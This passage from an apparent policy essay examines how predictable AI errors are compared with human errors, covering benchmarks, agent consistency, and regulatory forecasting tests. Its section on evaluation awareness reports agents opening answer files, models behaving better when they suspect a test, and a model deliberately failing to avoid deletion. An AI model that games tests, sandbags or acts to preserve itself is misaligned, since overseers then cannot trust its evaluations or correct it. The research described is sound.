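Later evidence shows that models' errors do cluster, contrary to what had been claimed. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for topics on which a model got at least a third of the questions wrong. In the health section of a large multiple-choice exam, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, made 36.7% of its errors in two subjects. On 4,900 school maths problems covering 49 skills, it made 37.6% of its errors in five skills.

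The stronger GPT-4o had only one such skill, which contained 11.2% of its errors. If the problems were spread evenly over the skills, a supervisor could catch those errors by checking 2% of GPT-4o's answers. That is far better than checking at random, but it misses most of the errors. A better model will have fewer skills on which it fails a third of the time, so its remaining errors may be harder to summarize in a short warning.

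People's sense of difficulty is sometimes a good guide to where a model will fail. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and found that they did better on questions that human experts had rated as less difficult and more feasible to predict. In maths and programming, however, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what is difficult for people, so people who rely on their own sense of difficulty may look for errors in the wrong places.

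Researchers call AI's uneven ability across tasks "jagged". The economist Joshua Gans, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), argues that a tool's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether people can find where it is reliable. He cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

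### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people decide what a model can do. Survey participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from arithmetic to law and moral philosophy.

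For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers therefore began to favour pairs that seemed likely to change people's expectations. They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise their estimates. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, BERT correctly distinguished them about 81% of the time. Its predictions suggest that people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (a 46% chance) than after a right one (32%).

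A more capable model can do worse in practice if people misjudge where to use it. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two imaginary models, illustrated here with numbers that are not from their paper. Users have 100 questions each on arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. Model A can answer only the arithmetic, and its users soon learn to ask it nothing else, so they get 100 right answers. Model B can answer the arithmetic and the advanced calculus but not the basic calculus. Its users see it solve advanced problems, trust it with all 300 questions and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

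Model B is at least as good as model A on every question, but a third of the answers its users receive are wrong. B's users are worse off than A's if a wrong answer harms them more than a right answer helps them.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers used BERT to estimate what people would expect of eight models on 500 pairs of questions. A model scored well if people were confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. They then gave wrong answers more weight, to represent users who need to be very sure before relying on a model.

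| Model | Right and wrong answers count equally | Wrong answers count 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when right and wrong answers had equal weight, and the worst when wrong answers had the heaviest weight. Alpaca, a much smaller model, went from worst to best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

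The reversal is very small. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong. A score of 0.379 means that they would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% probability of success on those questions, and Alpaca about 61%. With only 500 pairs, a difference of one percentage point could be due to chance. The more striking result is that people would have expected each model to succeed more often than not on the questions it got wrong. But most of the pairs were unrelated, so the answer people saw gave them little basis for a prediction.

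Nobody in the study had to predict how a person would answer, so it can't show that language models are harder to predict than people, although the calculus example relies on the reasonable assumption that someone who can do advanced calculus can also do basic calculus. People misjudge other people too, as did the executives who expected experts to differ by 10%. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, and the best of those would get most of these questions right.

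### Errors on easy tasks

People who expect the same tasks to be hard for a model as for a person should be especially worried when the model fails at an easy one. Anthis and colleagues tested this in their experiment with AI-drawn diagrams, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| People bid less for the tool after seeing more errors | Supported: 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
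| Errors on easy tasks lower bids more than errors on hard tasks | Not supported: 23 and 25 cents |
| This gap is wider after several errors than after one | Not supported: the gap was 1 cent after several errors and 2 cents after one |
| Errors on easy tasks lower bids at least as much as two extra errors on hard tasks, within a margin of 5 cents | Supported for three easy errors against five hard ones, but not for one against three |

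Participants watched the tool's attempts in rough order of difficulty, either easiest first or hardest first, so that they could spot the pattern. Before each attempt, they guessed whether it would succeed, and they earned ten cents for each correct guess.

People's bids depended only weakly on what they had seen. With 50 cents at stake, someone who took the record at face value and wanted to maximise their expected winnings would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. The actual difference was 6 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may have made them cautious even when it had a good record.

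Average bids also can't show whether people learned where the tool fails. After seeing five errors on easy tasks, a person who understood the pattern would bid high for hard diagrams and low for easy ones. After five errors on hard tasks, they would do the opposite, and the average bid could be about the same in both cases. Analyzing bids for easy and hard diagrams separately would be a better test of whether people can predict the tool's failures.

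Anthis and colleagues found a possible exception among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. After five errors, these participants bid significantly less if the errors had been on easy tasks. Other participants may have already heard that AI fails at simple things. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation. They suggest testing less obvious error patterns, such as errors that occur only when a label contains unusual characters, and expect these to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do.

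### Whether models show their ignorance

A supervisor doesn't have to foresee a model's error if the model declines to answer instead of making it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) measures how often models do this with a set of factual questions that they may decline to answer. It divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers and refusals. The firm calls the result the "hallucination rate", though "guessing rate" would be more accurate, because it measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer.

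The figures for autumn 2026 vary widely. The highest and lowest rates for leading models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (both 2026).

| Model | Developer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
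| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, so of the other 40 questions it would get about 24 wrong and decline 16. The second has a guessing rate of 4%, so it would get about two wrong and decline 38. Of the answers each model gives, 28% of the first model's would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the second's.

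The two models have the same accuracy, but the second is much easier to supervise. Someone who forecasts success after seeing only whether the model has declined would have an expected Brier score of 0.17 for the first and 0.016 for the second. IDx-DR is easier to supervise for the same reason, because it gives no result for a poor photograph. But a refusal doesn't help a manager who has to decide beforehand which work to give the model.

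Schneier and Sanders' description therefore fits some models much better than others. According to figures Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September, it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a guessing rate of 92%, better than its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which had a rate of 51%. A regulator can't treat hidden ignorance as a property of AI in general when two models from the same company differ this much.

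A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from about the same time. Argon's low rate is more impressive because Argon is also very capable, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes its high overall score partly to making fewer such guesses. But Carbon, which led the firm's overall ranking in late October, guessed more often than Argon, so greater ability doesn't always bring a lower rate. The test also doesn't show how often people would guess on the same questions.

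Models can also estimate their chances before they attempt a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming problems before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the problems they could solve from those they couldn't. A supervisor could therefore learn something from the estimates after correcting for overconfidence. In *SciPredict*, models' stated confidence didn't separate their right predictions from their wrong ones, and experts' ratings of the questions were much more useful.

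### Statistical forecasts of success

A separate program, called an assessor, can often predict a language model's success better than the model itself can. Researchers train the assessor on a record of which questions the model got right, and it estimates the model's chance of success on a new question. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites earlier work by Schellaert and colleagues in which assessors predicted success better than models' own confidence did across more than 100 tasks.

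An assessor may learn patterns that hold only for the questions it was trained on. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for pairs of models and assessors, checks for this by training each assessor on one exam, then testing it on new questions from that exam and on a different set of tasks.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting a model's success that works better on new tasks. The researchers created 18 scales to rate what a question demands, including logical reasoning, various kinds of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The researchers then test the model whose success they want to predict on 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks, to see how its success falls as each demand rises.

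Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four of the scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Nobody could predict this from an average score. Zhou and colleagues point out that the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but this figure doesn't help anyone predict whether it will solve a particular problem, even one known to be very easy.

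In tests on 15 models, assessors that used these ratings made better forecasts than those that worked directly from the question text, especially on new tasks and exams. The ratings also give a supervisor a reason for each expected failure. But exam questions are much shorter and tidier than most jobs, and someone has to measure a model's abilities again whenever the developer changes it.

Developers can also look inside the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes a simple statistical formula that predicts how often a model would answer a question correctly over repeated attempts, using the model's internal activity after it reads the question and before it starts to answer. By using these predictions to choose a model for each question, the researchers matched the accuracy of another approach at 70% lower cost. A doctor or claims manager who uses a model through a website can't see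 this activity, so the model may be much more predictable to its developer than to them.

People without such tools do poorly. Zhou and colleagues cite a test by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which people forecast GPT-4's successes only marginally better than chance. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions and were right 61.4% of the time. Reading the model's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy to only 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They were right more than 80% of the time when a follow-up changed only a quantity or degree, but did worse than chance, at 36%, when it reversed an assumption.

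These studies used different models and questions, so they don't show how much better assessors would do than people on the same test. They also differed in whether the task was to predict the model's answer or to predict whether that answer would be right. Still, the results suggest that a model can be fairly predictable to a well-equipped forecaster and close to unpredictable to an ordinary user.

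Training can help people predict where a language model will fail. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 anticipated its failures better the second time. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

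The training helped on some subjects and hurt on others. Participants' accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied warnings to questions the warnings didn't fit. Better descriptions of a model's weaknesses might help. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a list of a model's errors and asked what they had in common, its answers were usually closer to the known weak topics than those of the method used to produce the training material.

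Even good training in where a model fails can soon go out of date. On the school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five weak skills and GPT-4o had one. A teacher who had memorised the five and then switched to GPT-4o would have avoided using it for at least four of them with little reason.

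## Whether an AI agent does the same thing twice

A supervisor who knows where a language model often fails still can't predict its results well if it passes a task on Monday and fails the same task on Tuesday. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Results can vary even when the temperature is set to zero to remove that randomness. Rabanser and colleagues note that computers round numbers differently depending on the order of the calculations, and that on a shared server this order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and an agent that takes dozens of steps may then reach a different result.

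To measure how much agents vary, the researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates a customer service desk where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They excluded the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where possible. Princeton CITP's *NIST benchmark reliability* reports that the February 2026 version of the study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs.

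The twelve metrics fall into four groups:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How well the agent copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, all based on the agent's own confidence |
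| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm this does |

Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters.

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this contrast arises because robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and every agent already scored at least 0.84 for it, which left little room to rise. The newest models on the tracker, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

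### Scoring five attempts

The metric closest to the everyday meaning of consistency is outcome consistency. For each task, it is

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly. An agent's score is the average over all tasks.

The February version used a different formula, in which four readers found a mistake. The formula divided the sample variance of the runs by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. But the sample variance estimates the variance of a larger population, so with five runs it is 5/4 of the variance actually observed. Any mixture of successes and failures therefore gave 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which the researchers' software raised to 0.

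| Successful runs out of five | February formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

An agent that succeeded on exactly four of five runs of every task would have scored 0 under the old formula, slightly lower than an agent whose success on each run depended on a coin toss. The corrected formula gives the first agent 0.36 and the second an average of 0.2.

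The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, which the researchers still consider modest. Even a small chance of failure matters when an agent has to succeed every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five.

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Changes in order make an agent's work harder to audit, even when the result is right. Judging by the tracker's scores, the cost, time and number of steps typically varied between runs by 20% to 40% of their average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

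### What one earlier attempt reveals

The scores are easier to interpret as the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. If four of five runs succeed, four of the ten possible pairs of runs differ. In general, if outcome consistency over five runs is C, the share of pairs that differ is 0.625 × (1 − C).

| Agent's place on the tracker | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Pairs of runs that differ | Pairs that would differ if every task were equally likely to fail |
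|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 74.6% | 0.83 | 11% | 38% |
| 2nd | 79.0% | 0.87 | 8% | 33% |
| 7th | 50.3% | 0.55 | 28% | 50% |
| 15th | 16.7% | 0.80 | 13% | 28% |

These figures are approximate because they come from rounded scores averaged over both benchmarks. But they show that each agent fails largely the same tasks from run to run, and that the last agent is fairly consistent mainly because it keeps failing.

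Seeing one earlier run helps an observer predict whether the second-ranked agent will succeed at a task. The agent has about an 81% chance of failing a task it has already failed once, and about a 5% chance of failing one it has already completed once. Forecasts based on one earlier run would have an expected Brier score of about 0.07, compared with 0.17 for forecasts based only on the agent's average accuracy. In this respect the agent is more like the claims assessor whose errors fall on recognisably hard cases than the model whose errors can fall anywhere.

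This works only if the same task comes up again, and customers seldom word a request the same way. When the researchers had another model reword the instructions without changing their meaning, the top-ranked agent's success rate fell from about 75% to 63%, though the same agent lost no accuracy when a fifth of its tool calls were liable to fail. An airline that had watched the agent handle "cancel my booking" could therefore wrongly predict how it would handle "I don't need this flight any more".

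### The agent's own forecast

Rabanser and colleagues' predictability metrics compare an agent's own confidence rating, rather than an observer's forecast, with the result of the task. The agent gives this rating after finishing the task, so the rating could help a supervisor decide which finished work to check, but not which tasks to give the agent.

An agent can be bad at judging its own work and still be easy for others to forecast. The tracker's least accurate agent gave confidence ratings with a Brier score of 0.57, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. Someone who knew the agent's record could give each task a 16.7% chance of success and score about 0.14.

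Most of the other agents do poorly in the same comparison. The tracker's figures suggest that only three of the 15 rated their own work more accurately than a forecast that gave every task the agent's average success rate. The second-ranked agent scored 0.20 (lower is better), against 0.17 for the average-based forecast and 0.07 for one based on a single earlier run. An agent's past attempts can therefore be a better guide to whether its latest one succeeded than the agent's own opinion.

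Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, an agent's ability to tell its successes from its failures, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Errors in the tests can make agents look overconfident. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability scores rose for almost every agent, because the answer key had marked some confident, correct work as wrong.

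### Longer reasoning and less repeatable errors

Outcome consistency records only whether an agent succeeds. Hägele and colleagues instead measured how much of a model's total error is bias, which repeats, and how much is variance, which doesn't. In summer 2025 they tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions and real programming problems. For programming, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed, so they could distinguish an agent that always broke the same feature from one that broke a different feature each time.

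Question difficulty alone can't explain why variance's share of the error grew as models reasoned longer. Harder questions might both take longer and produce more scattered answers, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in answers longer than the median for that question than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. This suggests that if an agent takes much longer than usual on a familiar task, a second run may well give a different answer.

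By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget, which lets them think longer on every question, improved their performance and slightly reduced the share of variance for every model except Sonnet 4. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of variance on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share stayed level or rose slightly as model size increased.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay, objects that this share doesn't show how large the error is. In its example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model hardly ever goes wrong, but it counts as extremely "incoherent" in the paper's terms because almost all of its error is variance. The essay also argues that the paper's experiments couldn't support its conclusions about far more advanced AI.

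An imaginary upgrade shows why the objection matters for forecasting:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Variance as a share of error | 25% | 75% |

Variance has fallen by 85%, although its share of the error has tripled. Nobody can learn to predict this part of the error, so its size limits how accurate a forecast can be. By that measure, the new model is much easier to forecast, but a regulator who looked only at variance's share of the error would conclude the opposite.

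One of the paper's authors replied below the essay and accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for advanced AI. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues explain that they care mainly about "what do errors look like, rather than how frequently they occur". The criticism does not refute the finding about longer reasoning, and even according to the essay, the paper could have honestly reported it.

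### Asking again, or asking another model

Averaging several answers from the same model removes much of the variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, so averaging ten answers left about a tenth of it. The bias didn't change, because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Averaging is also impractical for many agents, because actions such as issuing an airline refund can't be repeated and averaged.

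Asking models from different developers removes less of the bias if those models make the same mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite 2025 research by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues as evidence that models' errors become highly aligned as the models grow larger and more capable. Rabanser and colleagues warn that agents often share training data and fail in correlated ways.

If three models each decide 10% of insurance claims wrongly and the majority decision takes effect, that decision is wrong on 2.8% of claims when the models' errors are independent. It is wrong on 5.8% when half of each model's errors are on claims that all three get wrong and the rest are independent.

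The shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. When all three models agree, they are wrong about 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5.8% of the time with the shared errors. A supervisor who checks only the claims on which the models disagree would miss nearly all the shared errors. As with the two readers in breast screening, a second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from those of the first.

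Shared errors have one advantage for forecasters. If one company discovers that its model misreads claims with two dates, other companies have a reason to check theirs, even if it comes from a different developer. But an insurer that covers all these companies can't assume their losses will come at different times.

### The missing human baseline

Neither of these experiments repeated the same tasks with people, so they can't show whether an agent is less consistent than the worker it would replace. The closest Hägele and colleagues come to a human comparison is a 2023 survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, well-known humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to those the first group ranked as more intelligent. The survey collected opinions and didn't measure how any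 of the humans behaved.

A proper comparison would give customer service staff the same airline requests several times. An agent can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, but with people, researchers would have to space the repeats far apart or hide them among many other requests, so that staff didn't repeat an answer they remembered.

They would also have to decide whether to compare the agent with one person or with a whole office. Employees who are each consistent may still disagree with one another, as underwriters do. An agent that gives different outcomes on one in ten repeated requests could therefore be less predictable than any single employee but more predictable to customers than the staff as a group.

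### When a model suspects a test

Test results predict how an agent will behave in use only if it behaves the same way when tested. Some of the agents in Rabanser and colleagues' study had clues that they were being tested. Their folder names included "GAIA", the name of the test, and one file they could open contained the correct answers. In many cases, agents went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version of the study, but other tests may have similar ones.

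Models can also recognise a test from its content, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic looks for it by examining a model's internal activity during automated behavioural tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), reports that in 43% of these tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced one of its choices.

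These figures don't show whether the influence made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anyone adjusting a test result needs to know both, as Cheema argues. A model that recognises every test but always behaves the same way would be no harder to forecast than one that recognises none.

Evidence from older models suggests that tests can make a model look better than it is. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they increased it. What a model writes may not reveal this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions.

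A hypothetical agent breaks a company rule in 1% of the tasks it suspects are tests and 5% of the others. It suspects a test in 80% of test tasks and 10% of real ones.

| | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the agent suspects a test | 80% | 10% |
| Tasks in which it breaks the rule | 1.8% | 4.6% |

Running ten times as many tests would measure the 1.8% more precisely but wouldn't bring it closer to 4.6%. If the next version recognised every test, the measured rate would fall to 1%, and the company might take this for an improvement even if behaviour in use hadn't changed. Repeating each task five times wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the agent could be very consistent both in tests and in use but behave differently in the two settings.

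People behave differently under observation too. Learner drivers know when they are taking a driving test, and the nuclear crews at Halden knew they were in a simulator. Such tests are good evidence of skill, because a learner who can't park can't fake it, but weaker evidence of whether someone will keep to the speed limit when nobody is watching. The same is broadly true of AI agents. One that misunderstands an airline's refund policy will probably do so in a test as well, so suspicion of being tested should distort forecasts of rule-breaking more than forecasts of honest mistakes. But a model can also hide its ability. IAPS describes one that worked out all the right answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

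A company can rely less on tests if it also monitors the agent at work. Developers often have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. If the two agents also share blind spots, the monitor may miss the same errors that the tests missed.

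## How a regulator could write and test the requirement

The experiments with AI agents scored each agent's confidence in its own work and did not test people on the same tasks. To find out whether an AI system is as predictable as the person it would replace, a regulator would have to ask the same forecasters to predict what each would do.

### A matched forecasting test

Insurance claims suit such a test because people and software can decide the same claims. Suppose a regulator takes 1,000 old claims for which independent experts have agreed on the right decision. Twenty claims assessors decide 50 each, and the AI decides all 1,000. Before seeing any decisions, a panel of forecasters reads each claim and estimates how likely the assessor and the AI each are to get it wrong. The regulator then scores both sets of forecasts.

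The forecasters should be people who would rely on such forecasts, in this case claims supervisors. For a driverless car, they would include pedestrians and other drivers. If only the developer's engineers took part, a system could pass even though its failures would surprise everyone else, as the 737 MAX's software surprised the Lion Air pilots. The regulator would also need to repeat the test with new generations of AI. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which people's predictions became less reliable as systems became more capable.

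Each forecaster could first study 100 past decisions by the AI and 100 by the assessor, along with their results. The forecasters would still know more about people, from a lifetime of dealing with them, but the test should reflect this because real supervisors do too. If supervisors will have a program that predicts the AI's errors, the forecasters should also have it. Such a program may need thousands of the AI's past answers, far more than one employee could supply. The test should still allow the advantage this gives the AI, since it would also exist at work.

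The rule also has to specify whether forecasters see the finished work. A manager who assigns claims has only the file, while a supervisor who reviews decisions can also read the AI's reasons. *PredictaBoard* doesn't let its forecasting programs use a model's answers, partly because models can learn to write persuasive answers that are wrong.

The regulator should choose the assessors at random from people who do the job. It should tell the forecasters which assessor has each file, because a supervisor would know that. In a test of what customers can predict, the regulator would withhold the assessor's name.

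If the forecasts for the AI are poor, the regulator could run the AI several times on each claim to see how much of its error is random and therefore impossible to forecast. Better training for supervisors might help with the rest, because those errors follow a pattern that the forecasters haven't found.

### How the choice of score decides the result

In the earlier example, a person and a model each get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. The person makes 90 of those errors on 200 recognisably hard claims, while the model's errors are spread evenly. The Brier skill score compares forecasts with those of someone who knows only the overall error rate:

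skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecasts ÷ Brier score of that simpler forecaster).

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, and forecasts no better than the simpler forecaster's have a skill of 0. For the person, the best forecasts score 0.0594 and the simpler forecaster scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the skill is 1 − 0.0594/0.09, or about 0.34, compared with 0 for the model.

The table adds two safer models that make only 10 errors each. One spreads its errors evenly, and the other makes nine of its 10 on the 200 hard claims, the same proportion as the person.

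| | Errors | Best Brier score | Best skill score | Errors left after a perfect check of 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 0.059 | 0.34 | 10 |
| Model, errors spread evenly | 100 | 0.09 | 0 | about 80 |
| Safer model, errors spread evenly | 10 | 0.0099 | 0 | about 8 |
| Safer model, errors concentrated like the person's | 10 | 0.0096 | 0.03 | 1 |

If the rule required a skill score at least as high as the person's, all three models would fail, including the two that make a tenth as many errors. The last model's failure is the strangest, because a supervisor would know exactly which claims to check. Its skill score is low because it has only a 4.5% chance of getting even a hard claim wrong, so no forecaster can be confident that it will err on a particular claim.

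A company could also raise its skill score by making its product worse. If it made the safer model, whose errors are evenly spread, fail all 50 flood claims among the 1,000, the model's errors would rise from 10 to about 60 and its skill score from 0 to 0.83.

Both safer models would easily pass a rule based on the raw Brier score, but mostly because they are accurate. Their scores are almost the same, although one leaves about eight times as many errors as the other after checking.

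The last column is closer to what a supervisor needs. A regulator could require that, after the same amount of checking, the AI's work contain no more errors than the person's. Both safer models would pass and the original model would fail. The result depends on how many claims the supervisor has time to check, and it assumes that checking catches every error. This requirement would not help protect a pedestrian, who can't check a car's decision before stepping into the road.

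The test also has to be large enough. With 1,000 claims and ideal forecasts, the person's measured skill score would fall between about 0.27 and 0.41 in 95% of tests. With 100 claims, the range would be roughly 0.11 to 0.57. Safer systems need even more cases. They make only about ten errors in 1,000 claims, so a regulator who wanted to study 100 errors by one of them would need about 10,000 claims.

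### Rare disasters and shared failures

The Brier score counts a trivial underpayment and a refusal that ruins the claimant as equally serious errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to the US standards agency NIST, recommends that AI evaluations report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were, as well as averages. In a forecasting test, the panel could separately estimate the chance of a serious error.

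Even then, the Brier score hardly penalises someone who badly underestimates a rare event. If a serious error occurs in one case in 1,000 and a forecaster puts the chance at one in a million, their expected Brier score is only 0.1% worse than if they had given the true probability. Their expected logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, would be about 75% worse. A regulator could use it to detect a safety case built on an overconfident forecast, but only after enough cases for the error to appear. One unlucky forecast can also outweigh thousands of good ones.

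To catch shared failures, the regulator also needs forecasts of totals, such as the chance that more than 50 of a fleet's 1,000 cars will fail on the same day. If all the cars fail together on one day in 1,000, as in the earlier example, or about once every three years, it could take decades to check whether the forecasts were accurate.

A stress test would give an answer sooner. The regulator could ask the panel to predict how many copies of a system would fail, then switch off the traffic lights in a simulated city or give every copy of a claims system the same unusual file. Where several AI agents work together, the test should cover the whole group. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that other agents may accept one agent's faulty output as a premise, which causes correlated failures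 that are hard to trace.

### Testing again after an update

The same response recommends retesting agents at regular intervals, because developers update their models often and newer ones are not always more reliable. A regulator could follow the European Union's AI Act in deciding which updates need a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, if a change may affect a high-risk system's compliance with the Act, such as new software architecture, the system counts as new and must be assessed again. Changes to systems that keep learning in use are exempt if the company set them out in advance and the original assessment covered them.

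A forecasting test could start with a step that needs no new forecasts. The regulator would run the updated AI on the original claims and score the panel's old forecasts against the new decisions. Suppose an AI used to make the same errors as the person in the example, and an update cuts its errors from 100 to 60 but spreads them evenly across the claims. The Brier score of the old forecasts would rise from 0.059 to 0.089. A supervisor who kept checking the same 200 claims would miss 48 errors instead of 10, even though the new version is more accurate.

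If the old forecasts still worked, the company could release the update without a new panel. If they didn't, supervisors would need new training and the regulator would need a new test. The regulator would have to keep the claims secret and replace them from time to time, because a company could otherwise adjust its software to do well on them.

### Five ways to use the scores

The most direct version of the proposal sets **human level as a minimum**, so the AI's score must be at least as good as the person's. Because test scores vary by chance, an AI exactly as predictable as the person would pass a simple comparison only about half the time. The regulator therefore has to decide whether the company must prove that its system is good enough, as EASA required for flights with one pilot at the controls, or whether the system passes unless the test shows that it is worse.

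With **a fixed threshold**, like those the FDA used for IDx-DR, a company knows its target in advance and nobody has to test people again for each product. But skill scores depend heavily on the mix of cases in the test, so a threshold would mean little unless the regulator also fixed that mix. The person in the example has a skill score of 0.34 on all 1,000 claims but 0 on the 200 hard ones alone, because every hard claim has the same 45% chance of error.

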